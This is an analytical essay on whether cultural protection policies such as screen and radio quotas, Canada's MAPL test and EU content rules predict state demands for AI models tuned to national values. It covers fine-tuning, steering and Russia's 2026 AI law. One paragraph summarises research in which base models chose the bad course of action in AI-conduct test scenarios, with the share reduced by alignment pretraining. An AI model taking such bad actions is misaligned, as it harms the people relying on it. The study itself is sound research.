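# What cultural protection policy predicts about state demands for AI tuned to national values

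## Cultural protection, sovereign AI and how a model gets its values

Cultural protection policy means the laws and spending by which a state favours its own films, music, broadcasts, books or language over foreign ones. Britain set an early quota for British films in cinemas with the Cinematograph Films Act of 1927, and Brazil, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea and others later adopted screen quotas of their own. Governments now want AI models that reflect their nation's values, which sounds similar. Whether a century of quotas, levies and subsidies can predict how that demand will go depends on what the two have in common.

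### The forms of cultural protection

The best-known tool is the content quota, which requires a minimum share of airtime, screen days or catalogue to be national content. At least 35% of the music on Canadian radio must be Canadian, and a 1994 French law set the share of French-language songs at 40%. A prominence rule, or discoverability rule, requires a platform to make national content easy to find, for instance on a streaming service's opening screen. A levy funds national content through a compulsory payment, usually a share of revenue, while a subsidy funds it from the public budget. Language laws require the national language for certain uses, and France's Toubon Law of 1994 covers advertising, workplaces and commercial contracts. The cultural exception, which France brought into world trade talks in 1993, exempts culture from the free-trade commitments that apply to other goods and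 services.

States combine these tools. The European Union began with broadcasters, which under a 1989 directive had to give most of their transmission time to European works. In 2018 it tightened the rules for streaming services. According to *Cultural Exception, Single Market Objectives and Regulatory Gaming* (Colangelo, 2026), these services must now meet catalogue quotas and prominence requirements, and a member state may also make them help pay for the production of European works, even if they are based in another member state.

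The case for treating culture differently from other trade rests on the claim, made in UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity, that cultural goods "convey identities, values and meanings" and so have more than commercial value. The convention's text is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 18 May 2006* (2006). Article 6 allows states to regulate, fund domestic work, secure room for it among everything on offer, set rules on language and support public broadcasting. Under Article 2, however, nobody may invoke the convention to infringe human rights, including freedom of expression. The same reasoning extends easily to AI, because if a film conveys values, a system that explains history to schoolchildren and advises their parents presumably conveys more.

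### Sovereign AI, and which part of it concerns values

Sovereign AI is AI over which a state claims control, whether through ownership, location, data, law or the model's behaviour. This definition is broad because people use the phrase loosely. *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025) dates the phrase's popularity to February 2024, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, and says almost no country can control every layer, from minerals and chips to applications. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty", in which a state controls some layers and depends on foreigners for the rest.

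Much of what companies sell as sovereign AI concerns the lower layers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. These packages provided computing infrastructure, control over data and local deployment of models, but they often changed how a country depended on the seller without ending that dependence. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion of its revenue from sovereign AI.

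A country can own the data centre, the chips and the data and still run a model whose judgements someone else set. CSET describes how the Chinese firm Zhipu AI offers foreign governments Chinese models on hardware inside their own borders. Conversely, a paragraph of instructions can shift the answers of a model that runs on another continent. Control of infrastructure and data is therefore separate from control of behaviour, and demands for national values concern behaviour. Ray also separates them, listing "value alignment" beside legality, economic competitiveness and national security.

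Value tuning means changing, by training or by instructions, which judgements, priorities and refusals a model shows. A national model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, is one that developers build or adapt inside a country, with state backing, for that country's users. A localised model is a foreign company's global model adapted to one country's language, law or norms, such as the version of ChatGPT planned for the United Arab Emirates. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and adapt. A values clause is a legal requirement that a work or a model conform to values the state has named, and it is the provision to look for in texts like Russia's AI law of 2026.

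### Where a model's values can change

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Pretraining on huge quantities of text produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use. Post-training then uses more specific material to bring out behaviour such as following instructions. After release, the operator can still add standing instructions and filters. A state can demand changes at any of these stages, and changes cost much less at the later ones.

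Pretraining is the expensive stage, but it lets a state choose everything the model learns from. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million processor-hours on 4,096 chips, over some 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a guide for governments by a group that includes developers of Apertus and of Singapore's SEA-LION models.

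It is hard to test how much this choice affects a model's values, because doing so means pretraining several models that differ only in their text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test using models of 6.9 billion parameters. One model's pretraining text included synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the total. In test scenarios with a good and a bad course of action, the ordinary base model picked the bad one 45% of the time and the enriched model 9%. After identical post-training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The experiment concerned the conduct of AI systems, not national morals, and a model pretrained with documents about AI misbehaving was no worse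 than the ordinary one after post-training. Still, the results are decent evidence that pretraining text can give a model tendencies that later training does not remove.

Developers can use much less computing by continuing the pretraining of an existing open-weight model on regional text. SEA-LION's developers did this with Meta's Llama, for a model the same size as Apertus. According to Lu and colleagues, it took roughly 76,000 processor-hours, about one-eightieth of the Swiss effort. If the finding about late additions also holds for national values, which remains to be tested, this approach may instil them almost as deeply as training from scratch. However, the adapted model starts with whatever lean the original had.

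In post-training, developers set a model's manners and opinions more deliberately. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers in which the better one is marked. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through both stages, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning caused most of the change in values, and it did so quickly. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on a popular collection of real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training steps. The same model drifted towards supporting immigration when it was trained on synthetic tasks instead. Preference training usually changed little, because the better and worse answers in standard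 collections express almost the same values. It did change the models' values when the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed different ones.

Fine-tuning can exaggerate the slant of the training examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey answers from two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their examples, though less so when they reasoned before answering. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples removed the slant. One common form of preference training barely changed strongly partisan models when it used the same balanced examples, and it needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to make them balanced again. A ministry whose examples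 express one view 70% of the time may therefore get a model that expresses it much more often, and a later government that wants to restore the balance will have to choose its training method carefully.

Computing for this stage can cost relatively little. Lu and colleagues list $0.53 million for the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters. Suitable national examples are harder to obtain because people have to write and check them.

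Anyone with access to the parameters can also try activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) applied it to three open models for four cultures. The paper used the two axes that researchers use to place countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other, much as the two are correlated in human answers. A state that steers a model toward more religious values may therefore change its other values too.

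A standing instruction, or system prompt, is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. It costs almost nothing, but its effects are erratic. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 received a one-line prompt saying it was an average person from a named country answering a survey. The line reduced the distance between the model's answers and real survey answers from about 252 to 98 for Japan, but increased it from 153 to 209 for France.

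Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four other models. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a certain country closed about 2% of the gap between its answers and that country's. Asking it to answer as a person from that country closed 9%, and asking it to predict such a person's answer closed 21%. The gains were mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult, and these are likely to be among the ones a government cares about most.

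A filter is a separate program that checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks it, replaces it or lets it pass, without changing the model itself. Filters are cheap, quick to change and work well for blocking a list of subjects, but they cannot train a new view into the model. Filters and standing instructions also stay on the operator's system, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately can leave them out.

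### Three demands in one phrase

"Reflect our values" can mean that a model should handle the national language, laws, history and customs competently. It can mean that domestic firms and researchers should build the model, so that the money and skill stay in the country. Or it can mean that the model should give the state's preferred answers to contested moral and political questions, or avoid those questions.

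All of these motives have been attributed to SEA-LION. Lu and colleagues say the main one was to build capability, since Singapore wanted its own people to know how to train such models. The models also cover Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which many global models handle poorly. Ray records that around the launch, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the programme behind SEA-LION, complained that Western models had a "West Coast American bias" and were "very woke".

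The demands are worth distinguishing because different things satisfy them. A foreign company can meet a demand for competence with better data, or by giving the model local documents to consult. It can partly meet a demand for a political line overnight, with an instruction or a filter. But it cannot meet a demand for a domestic industry by tuning its model. What a government accepts is therefore better evidence of its aim than what it asks for.

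Cultural policy gives some reason to doubt the motives states give for wanting AI tuned to national values. Colangelo argues that EU members use cultural diversity as a pretext for subsidising their local economies, and that several of them steer money from streaming services towards national productions rather than other European ones. In AI, Tanner and colleagues worry that states use talk of sovereignty to cover a wish for more control over information. Official positions also vary. The African Union, in Ray's account, frames its values against neo-colonial influence, while Taiwan stresses democratic values against mainland China.

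### Forecasting from past cases

National value tuning is too new to have a track record, so forecasters have to draw on other cases. The usual method is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past cases that resemble the new one, looks at what usually happened in them, and adjusts for how the new case differs. For example, to forecast whether countries that restrict foreign chatbots will end up paying for domestic ones, one would find what share of the countries that restricted foreign films went on to subsidise domestic films, then adjust that share for differences such as the cost of a model compared with a film.

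Most of the difficulty in forecasting from past policies is choosing which ones to compare with value tuning. Film quotas, press licensing and internet filtering all partly resemble it, but they suggest rather different futures. Successful policies also get more attention than those a country dropped after a few years. A forecast should at least be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Most states that fund a national model will also oblige public offices to use it" meets that standard, while "States will care about culture" is too vague. What states did in 2025 and 2026 already provides some evidence for or against the first forecast.

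### How a model differs from a film or a broadcast

A film is the same for every viewer, and an official can watch, classify and count it, which is all a quota requires. A model generates a new answer each time, and the answer may change with the user's wording, language or stated country. A quota of 40% national content would have no obvious unit to count, and an inspector could only check a sample of answers.

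Films and songs also stay mostly within culture, whereas a model that retells a national legend will also draft contracts and explain vaccines. A demand about its values therefore affects the work of ministries that never had a film policy, and a change meant for one subject can alter the model's answers on another.

The largest difference may be that a model can be retuned after release. A film normally keeps its cut once it is in cinemas, whereas an operator can rewrite a model's standing instructions in an afternoon without telling anyone. A state can therefore ask for changes as often as it likes. Those changes may disappear with the next version, however, and Lu and colleagues note that the big commercial providers replace or retire versions within months to roughly a year.

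A model's origin is also harder to establish than that of a film, which has a producer, a crew and shooting locations. Singaporean developers built several versions of SEA-LION on top of American models. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, smaller models trained on another model's output acquired its political preferences, although that output contained no explicit opinion questions. To find out where a model's values came from, a regulator would have to trace the earlier models and data behind it, but developers of open-weight models often do not disclose all the data they used.

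## When states act against foreign content, and who asks them to

States have usually protected their culture after foreign works became cheap and popular. These works are cheap because a film or television series costs a lot to make but almost nothing to copy. A producer who has recovered the production cost at home can profit abroad even at very low prices, and a large home audience makes it much easier to recover that cost.

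### Why large countries undersell small ones

Suppose a large country has 100 million viewers, a small one has 5 million, and a successful series brings in 50 cents of advertising per viewer. In the large country the series earns $50 million, so its producer can spend $20 million on it and profit without selling it abroad. In the small country a successful series earns $2.5 million, so a producer who depends on home viewers can spend perhaps $2 million. Having covered its costs at home, the large country's producer can offer the $20 million series to the small country's broadcaster for $200,000.

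The small country's producer could export too, and then both would be selling to the same 105 million people. Hoskins and Mirus (1988), in *Reasons for the US dominance of the international trade in television programmes*, used the idea of a cultural discount to explain why the large country's producer would still earn more. A programme loses some of its appeal abroad because viewers there find its style, values and institutions harder to identify with. Without a discount, each producer could earn $52.5 million. If foreign programmes lose 40% of their value in both countries, the large country's producer earns $51.5 million, a loss of only $1 million, because nearly all its viewers are at home. The small country's producer earns $32.5 million, a loss of $20 million.

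The discount can also be too small to protect the small country's producer at home. Its broadcaster can spend $2 million on a local series that earns $2.5 million, or $200,000 on an import that earns $1.5 million after the discount. Viewers prefer the local series, but it makes a profit of $0.5 million, while the import makes $1.3 million. The discount would have to exceed 72% for the local series to be more profitable.

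Trade figures from the 1980s fit this account. Hoskins and Mirus cite an estimate that in 1983 the United States supplied 44% of the programme hours imported by Western Europe, 70% of those imported by Canada and nearly 90% of those imported by the Philippines. But Hollywood had other advantages, including the English language, and these figures don't show how much of the US share was due to the size of its home market.

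Developers of AI models have the same problem on a larger scale. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a 2025 Taipei Times column that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, cost billions of dollars to build. The Mongolian company Egune AI built its own model because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian poorly. "Nobody helps us, because our market is too small," its founder, Badral Sanlig, told Thorbecke. Egune had about 20,000 daily users at the time, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

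The comparison with television is imperfect, though. Each answer from a model uses some computing, so each extra user costs the exporter a little. More importantly, some exporters give their models away. Meta and Alibaba release open-weight models that foreign developers can adapt, as SEA-LION's developers did with Llama, whereas studios don't give foreign rivals finished films to re-edit and sell. The cultural discount also varies by use. A programmer in Seoul may hardly notice that a model is American, but a pupil who asks it about Korean history may notice at once.

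### The public-good argument and the free-trade reply

Viewers gain from cheap imports, so such imports do not by themselves justify protection. The usual economic case for it is that national content benefits people who never pay for that content. A documentary about a country's civil war may leave voters better informed, and people who did not watch it also live under the government those voters elect. Broadcasters earn nothing from that wider benefit, so they make too few such programmes. A similar argument applies to language, because every book or collection of text in Mongolian makes the language a little more useful to everyone who speaks it.

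Free traders reply that the state can pay for valuable programmes directly and let people watch what they like the rest of the time. A quota leaves viewers with fewer of the programmes they prefer, and a broadcaster can fill it with cheap, uninformative quiz shows. Free traders also distrust the people who argue for protection. Hoskins and Mirus observed that artists who voice cultural concerns always stand to gain from the protection or subsidies they recommend, and that the influence of American programmes on viewers was open to dispute.

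This reply works better against quotas than against subsidies. Applied to AI, it supports paying for good public collections of text in the national language, which any developer, foreign or domestic, could use. But it does not address a government's concern that the foreign content itself does harm. If a chatbot shifts its users' moral views, a subsidised rival will help only the people who switch to it. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how strongly models influence their users and whether the models' values differ from the public's.

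### How long states waited

The table gives the time between each medium's arrival and the rule usually cited as the first protection against foreign content on it. Arrival means the first public film shows in London, the start of regular radio broadcasts in Montreal, the first satellite channel aimed at European viewers, and the launch of Netflix.

| Medium and place | Arrival | Protective rule | Lag |
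|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, Britain | 1896 | 1927, quota for British films | 31 years |
| Radio, Canada | 1920 | 1971, quota for Canadian music | 51 years |
| Satellite television, European Community | 1982 | 1989, majority of airtime for European works where practicable | 7 years |
| Streaming, European Union | 2012 | 2018, 30% of catalogues plus prominence | 6 years |
| Streaming, Canada | 2010 | 2023, Online Streaming Act | 13 years |

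Part of the apparent increase in states' speed comes from the choice of dates. American films took over British screens only during the First World War, about 12 years before the quota. Canada set up a public radio broadcaster in 1932, partly to counter American stations, long before it regulated the music on private ones. With those two adjustments, all five lags fall between six and thirteen years. The European Union arguably acted even faster on streaming, since a 2007 directive already required member states to have on-demand services promote European works, though it set no fixed share.

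Five cases from places known for protecting their culture cannot establish a general rule. If the pattern held for chatbots, protective rules would arrive between about 2028 and 2035, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But China's interim rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", have been in force since August 2023. A state that already supervises its media can extend that supervision to a new medium without waiting for imports to hurt a domestic industry.

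### Measuring how foreign a model is

Officials in the 1920s could count foreign films. The nearest equivalent for a model's values is the distance between its answers and a country's survey responses. Tao and colleagues made an influential early comparison in 2024 with five of OpenAI's GPT models. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to represent improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

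Newer models' answers still differ from a country's values when the question doesn't name the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ten World Values Survey questions and placed the answers on the survey's two-axis map beside those of 40 countries. When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position, farther than the average country is from the map's centre (0.40 units). Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

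That improvement is large, but the researchers had asked the models to estimate how a population would answer. A model may correctly estimate what most Thais think about divorce and still give a Thai user the same advice it would give a Californian. The estimates were also uneven in accuracy and out of date. Four of the five countries the models placed worst were in East and Southeast Asia (Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). For countries whose values had changed, the estimates matched a survey on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

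On a scale from 0 to 1, Wedgwood and colleagues found the models' default answers 0.31 to 0.37 away from national answers. Asking in the country's own language brought only Gemini closer, and only slightly. It moved Qwen, a Chinese model, further away. They also tested three small models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers. Asking for a prediction of national answers improved none of them as much as it improved GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and the Arabic model's predictions were slightly less accurate than its default answers. The global models were far larger, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-funded national model could do.

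A domestic developer does not guarantee domestic values either. In tests of 20 American and Chinese models, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that both the American and the Chinese models answered more like American participants than Chinese participants. A government that buys a model from a national company to get national values should therefore test whether the model reflects them.

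Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) show in *GYROval* that a model's values are hard to test because the result depends on the scenarios used. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and counted how often the models took the more secular or more emancipative one (the one favouring personal autonomy, equality and free expression). That share was 57% when the model acted on a user's behalf and 80% when it judged somebody else's behaviour. The subject mattered almost as much, with 76% for family scenarios and 58% for those about work. A ministry that wanted to show that chatbots were too liberal could therefore get a higher score by using family scenarios, and a company defending itself could get a lower one by using work scenarios.

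The ranking of the models was steadier than their scores, especially at the top and bottom. But GYROval has no human baseline, so it cannot show how far any model's answers are from those of Russians, Canadians or anyone else. Didenko and colleagues also used a single prompt template and a fixed order of options, with the secular or emancipative choice usually second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. They warn that other researchers have found large effects from rewording a prompt, and their own steady rankings do not rule out such effects.

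Governments have no agreed figure for AI comparable to the foreign share of cinema screens, so single incidents are likely to set off complaints instead. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. This contradicted the South Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. Thorbecke mentions a similar complaint, that ChatGPT writes "Sea of Japan" where Seoul prefers "East Sea", and a survey of moral values would have picked up neither complaint.

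### Who gains from the demand

Campaigns for protection often unite people who worry about culture with producers who would earn more from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups had reasons to want American shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays. In Britain the Federation of British Industries lobbied for the film quota of 1927 alongside politicians who feared Hollywood's influence on the empire. A filmmaker can want both the work and a national cinema, but a lobby's financial interest helps predict which measures it will keep pressing for.

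Domestic model builders and the companies that sell them equipment are the obvious beneficiaries of protection in AI. Yew and colleagues worry that the firms selling "sovereign" AI will define what sovereignty means. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI quoted by Thorbecke, suspects that Nvidia coined the phrase "sovereign AI" to sell more chips. Writers, musicians and filmmakers, who led earlier campaigns for protection, have a less obvious interest in how a chatbot answers moral questions.

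On 4 June 2026 the Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, known as *AI for All*. In it the government writes that "Canadian AI must support, reflect, and project Canadian culture", and warns that AI built elsewhere may not fully reflect Canadian values, languages or laws. This is close to the classic argument for broadcasting quotas.

The planned measures are more modest. The government promises tools that protect and promote French, and says that AI systems in its own offices will work equally well in both official languages. Creators get a programme worth 50 million Canadian dollars to help them use AI on their own terms, while a fund for growing technology companies gets $500 million and help with computing for smaller businesses gets $700 million. None of the listed actions tests a model for Canadian values or requires a foreign chatbot to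 adopt them. The closest is a promise to apply gender-based analysis to AI policy so that AI "reflects our values". In practice, the government is seeking AI that works well in French and a domestic industry, including through support for companies such as Cohere, the Toronto model developer.

The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE), which represents more than 50 Canadian cultural organisations, published a reply. In CDCE's *For a Sovereign AI in Canada* the coalition quotes the sentence about Canadian culture with approval and then makes five requests. It wants Canada to:

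- keep a copyright law based on prior consent, with no exception for text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of works, including for AI training);
- make developers disclose their training data;
- require labels on AI-generated content;
- give public money only to AI companies that respect copyright and pay for the works they use;
- press for an addition to UNESCO's 2005 convention that covers the digital environment.

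The coalition's supporting figures concern money and competition, including a projected 20% loss of income for creators by 2028 and an estimate that AI generates 44% of the music uploaded daily to the streaming service Deezer. The coalition does not ask for any model to give more Canadian answers. Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer identify the same priorities in *Canada's National AI Strategy*, an outside analysis for the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University in Toronto. They conclude that the government missed its chance to help the arts where it matters most to them, because it proposed neither copyright reform nor consent and payment for training on artists' work.

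The coalition's cultural argument is more than a cover for a pay claim. The coalition argues that a model would need to be trained on Canadian books, films and songs to reflect Canada, and that the owners of those works should agree to this and be paid. If licences are easy to buy, developers can meet both aims. If they are expensive or slow, developers may leave Canadian works out and train on whatever is free, which would produce models with less information about Canada. The strategy's discussion of valuable data covers health, energy, farming and several other fields but does not mention culture.

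The Canadian case also shows a split between creators and domestic companies that film policy mostly avoided. A quota for Canadian music helped both musicians and record companies. Requiring consent and payment for training data would help musicians but raise costs for the Canadian model builders the government wants to support. The old alliance may therefore divide into creators who want payment from every AI company and domestic AI companies that want protection from foreign ones.

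### Southeast Asian governments' reasons

Southeast Asian governments give more varied reasons, which David Lam sets out in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a 2026 commentary published by a Singaporean research institute. In December 2023, Singapore cited a "strategic need" to develop its own capability in language models. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 emphasises sovereignty over data, infrastructure and models. The Bangkok Declaration of February 2026 mentions values most plainly. In it, delegates from more than 100 countries said that owning the creation of models was necessary for them to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values".

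National AI models also have domestic producers who would gain from state support. Malaysia's ILMU model, launched in August 2025, comes from YTL, an infrastructure conglomerate that worked with Nvidia and hosts the model in its own data centre. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION, and its developers are working with the government on a platform for public services and hope the government will become a major customer. Lam thinks the main danger for such models is that they will attract too few users to justify the investment, particularly in smaller countries. Steady government orders would reduce that danger, so the developers have good reason to stress what foreign models get wrong.

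The region's firmest action against a foreign model had little to do with national culture. In late December 2025, xAI's Grok gained a feature that let users generate sexualised images of women and children without consent, which almost any government could object to. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok within weeks and lifted the bans after xAI restricted the feature. Lam argues that the episode shows the risk of depending on foreign models. It also shows that three countries without a leading AI company of their own could get a foreign one to change its product.

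### Who will ask first, and for what

The economics suggest that demands will come from countries large enough to have a domestic model builder but too small for it to do well on home sales alone. A national language other than English makes complaints more likely, because users notice a foreign model's mistakes sooner. Countries with very small markets have as much reason to complain, but they have less money to spend and fewer customers for a foreign company to lose. The Canadian reply suggests that organised creators will push for payment and leave demands about the model's opinions to others.

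From this we can predict that most democracies that adopt binding rules on AI in the name of national culture or values before the end of 2028 will have a domestic model builder and an official language other than English. We can also predict that their first such rules will concern language quality, public purchasing or training data. The prediction fails if most of these democracies start by prescribing how models must answer moral or political questions.

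Canada fits the prediction so far because it has a domestic AI company (Cohere), a French-speaking population and a policy of buying Canadian, although much of its strategy still consists of promises. South Korea is the kind of country the prediction describes, with its own language and a state-sponsored competition among five domestic companies to build a foundation model. Its rules may not fit, because the Dokdo complaint was about a political answer and Seoul could attach conditions about such answers to its funding. Switzerland and Singapore fit less well because publicly backed researchers built Apertus and SEA-LION without an established national AI company leading the work. The prediction doesn't cover the Grok bans, which concerned abusive images, but they suggest that a scandal can produce a binding rule faster than any cultural lobby. It also doesn't cover China's 2023 rules, which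 regulated AI answers from the start.

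## How the law decides what counts as national

Radio quotas for national songs and rules that ministries buy only national AI both require a definition of "national". For songs, films and programmes, regulators mostly look at who made the work, who controlled the production and where it took place. Russia adopted similar tests for AI models in July 2026 and added a test of the model's values.

### Four questions about a song

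Canada's test for songs dates from 1971 and is known as MAPL. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the country's broadcasting regulator, sets it out in the CRTC's *The MAPL system*. A song generally has to meet at least two of four conditions:

- Music: a Canadian composed all of the music.
- Artist: a Canadian is the principal performer of the music or the lyrics.
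- Performance: the recording took place wholly in Canada, or the song went out live from a performance wholly in Canada.
- Lyrics: a Canadian wrote all of the lyrics.

Here is how four well-known recordings score.

| Recording | Music | Artist | Performance | Lyrics | Canadian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Adams, "Summer of '69" (1984) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bryan Adams, "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You" (1991) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
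| Jeff Buckley, "Hallelujah" (1994) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Céline Dion, "My Heart Will Go On" (1997) | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Jeff Buckley's recording of "Hallelujah" counts as Canadian because Leonard Cohen of Montreal wrote the song, even though Buckley was a Californian and recorded it in New York State. Céline Dion is from Quebec, but her song doesn't count because two Americans wrote it and she recorded it in the United States.

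The Adams case caused the most trouble. Adams wrote the 1991 song with two non-Canadians, the American composer Michael Kamen and the producer Robert John "Mutt" Lange, and recorded it in London. Because he shared the writing with them, the song earned neither writing point. If Kamen and Lange had written all the music and Adams all the lyrics, it would have passed. Most of his album *Waking Up the Neighbours*, which he wrote with Lange, failed for the same reason.

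Adams protested loudly, and the CRTC added an exception for collaborations. A song co-written by a Canadian and a foreigner can now count as Canadian if the Canadian has at least half the credit for both music and lyrics and the song also meets the artist or performance condition. The exception applies only to songs performed live or recorded after 1 September 1991, so it excludes Adams's hit, which came out that June.

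A recording made before January 1972 needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and an instrumental qualifies if a Canadian composed it. The definition of a Canadian is also broad, covering citizens, permanent residents and anyone who ordinarily lived in Canada for the six months before contributing to the song. An American songwriter who has been living in Toronto for six months can therefore earn the points that Adams lost by working with Lange.

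Such results still draw complaints. The Griff, a student publication in Edmonton, complained that an album by the Toronto-born singer The Weeknd had too many foreign collaborators to qualify. Many participants in the CRTC's *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* credited MAPL with promoting Canadian talent but wanted more flexibility for Canadians who work abroad. The CRTC has been considering a new definition, which was apparently still pending in February 2026, judging by the law firm Fasken's review, *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026).

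These oddities are less of a flaw than they seem. The CRTC says MAPL's main purpose is to give Canadian performers, lyricists and composers more exposure, along with strengthening the music industry. It also praises the system as "very simple for the industry to implement and regulate", and applying it doesn't require the CRTC to judge whether a song expresses anything Canadian.

### Points for programmes, and European works

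Canadian television has used a longer version of the same idea. On the traditional scale, a drama needs six points out of ten. A Canadian director or screenwriter earns two points each, and the two leading performers, the cinematographer, production designer, composer and editor earn one each. The producer, at least one of the two leads, and either the director or the screenwriter must be Canadian, and most of the spending must go to Canadians.

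A series about policemen in Chicago can pass this test if enough Canadians make it. *The Handmaid's Tale* fails because American companies produce it, even though it adapts a novel by the Canadian writer Margaret Atwood and was shot largely in Ontario.

The CRTC revised the test on 18 November 2025, after 480 written submissions and a three-week hearing. *CRTC sets new definition of Canadian content for audio-visual broadcasting*, a summary by the law firm Blakes, lists new key creative roles among the changes. The CRTC's announcement, republished as *CRTC Updates Definition of Canadian Content* on a music publicist's site, That Eric Alper, describes the aim as letting Canadians "maintain meaningful control and benefit from their work". The test still counts people in creative roles, but more roles now qualify.

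Under that principle, a script written by an AI model presumably earns no points, because points go to Canadians in creative roles and software has no citizenship. The same should apply to a song whose lyrics a chatbot wrote, because MAPL requires a Canadian to have written all of them. It is much harder to say how the test would treat scenes that a Canadian screenwriter drafts with a chatbot and then rewrites, and the on-screen credit would be the same as if the screenwriter had not used one.

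The European Union's definition of "European works", which decides what fills its quotas, has no points. A work from a member state qualifies if authors and workers who live in Europe did most of the making and one of three further conditions holds:

- producers established in Europe made it;
- producers established in Europe supervised and actually controlled the production;
- European co-producers paid most of the cost, and no producer from outside Europe controlled the production.

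"Europe" here includes the EU and European countries that have joined the Council of Europe's convention on cross-border television, provided they do not discriminate against works from the EU. British programmes therefore still count after Brexit. *The Crown* qualifies, although it was made for Netflix, an American company, by a London producer that belongs to Sony of Japan. A programme's language, setting and subject do not affect whether it qualifies.

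National subsidy rules can be stricter about ownership. *A Very Long Engagement* (2004) is a French-language film about the First World War, adapted from a French novel, with a French director and mostly French actors. A Paris court nevertheless annulled its eligibility for French film subsidies because it found the production company was a front for the American studio Warner Bros.

Some regulators do look at content. Britain's cultural test for film tax relief offers 18 of its 35 points for cultural content, and a film needs 18 to pass. But these points depend mostly on facts an official can check in the script, such as where the story takes place, the nationality of the main characters and the language they speak.

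One advantage of tests like these is that producers can work out before filming whether they will qualify, and a rejected producer can show a court that the official miscounted. Officials also have less room to punish a film for its message. A test of "Canadian spirit" would offer none of this protection. But companies respond to a formal test by hiring people or setting up subsidiaries that meet its criteria, and the work itself may be no more national than before.

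### Russia's sovereign and national models

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI, on 26 July 2026. The law covers large foundation models. According to the fullest English summary, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) by the Moscow law firm Pepeliaev Group, such a model must have at least one billion parameters, be usable for many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. One billion is a low threshold for a language model, since Switzerland's Apertus has 70 times as many parameters. Thotahewage and Tarasenko, two lawyers at another Moscow firm, give GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of large foundation models in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026).

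The law creates two kinds of official status, "sovereign" and "national". Their requirements differ in only one respect.

| Test | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company under Russian control | Same |
| Components | A Russian developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | Foreign components allowed under an open-source licence, but a Russian developer determines the essential characteristics |
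| Data centres | In Russia and owned by a Russian entity | Same |
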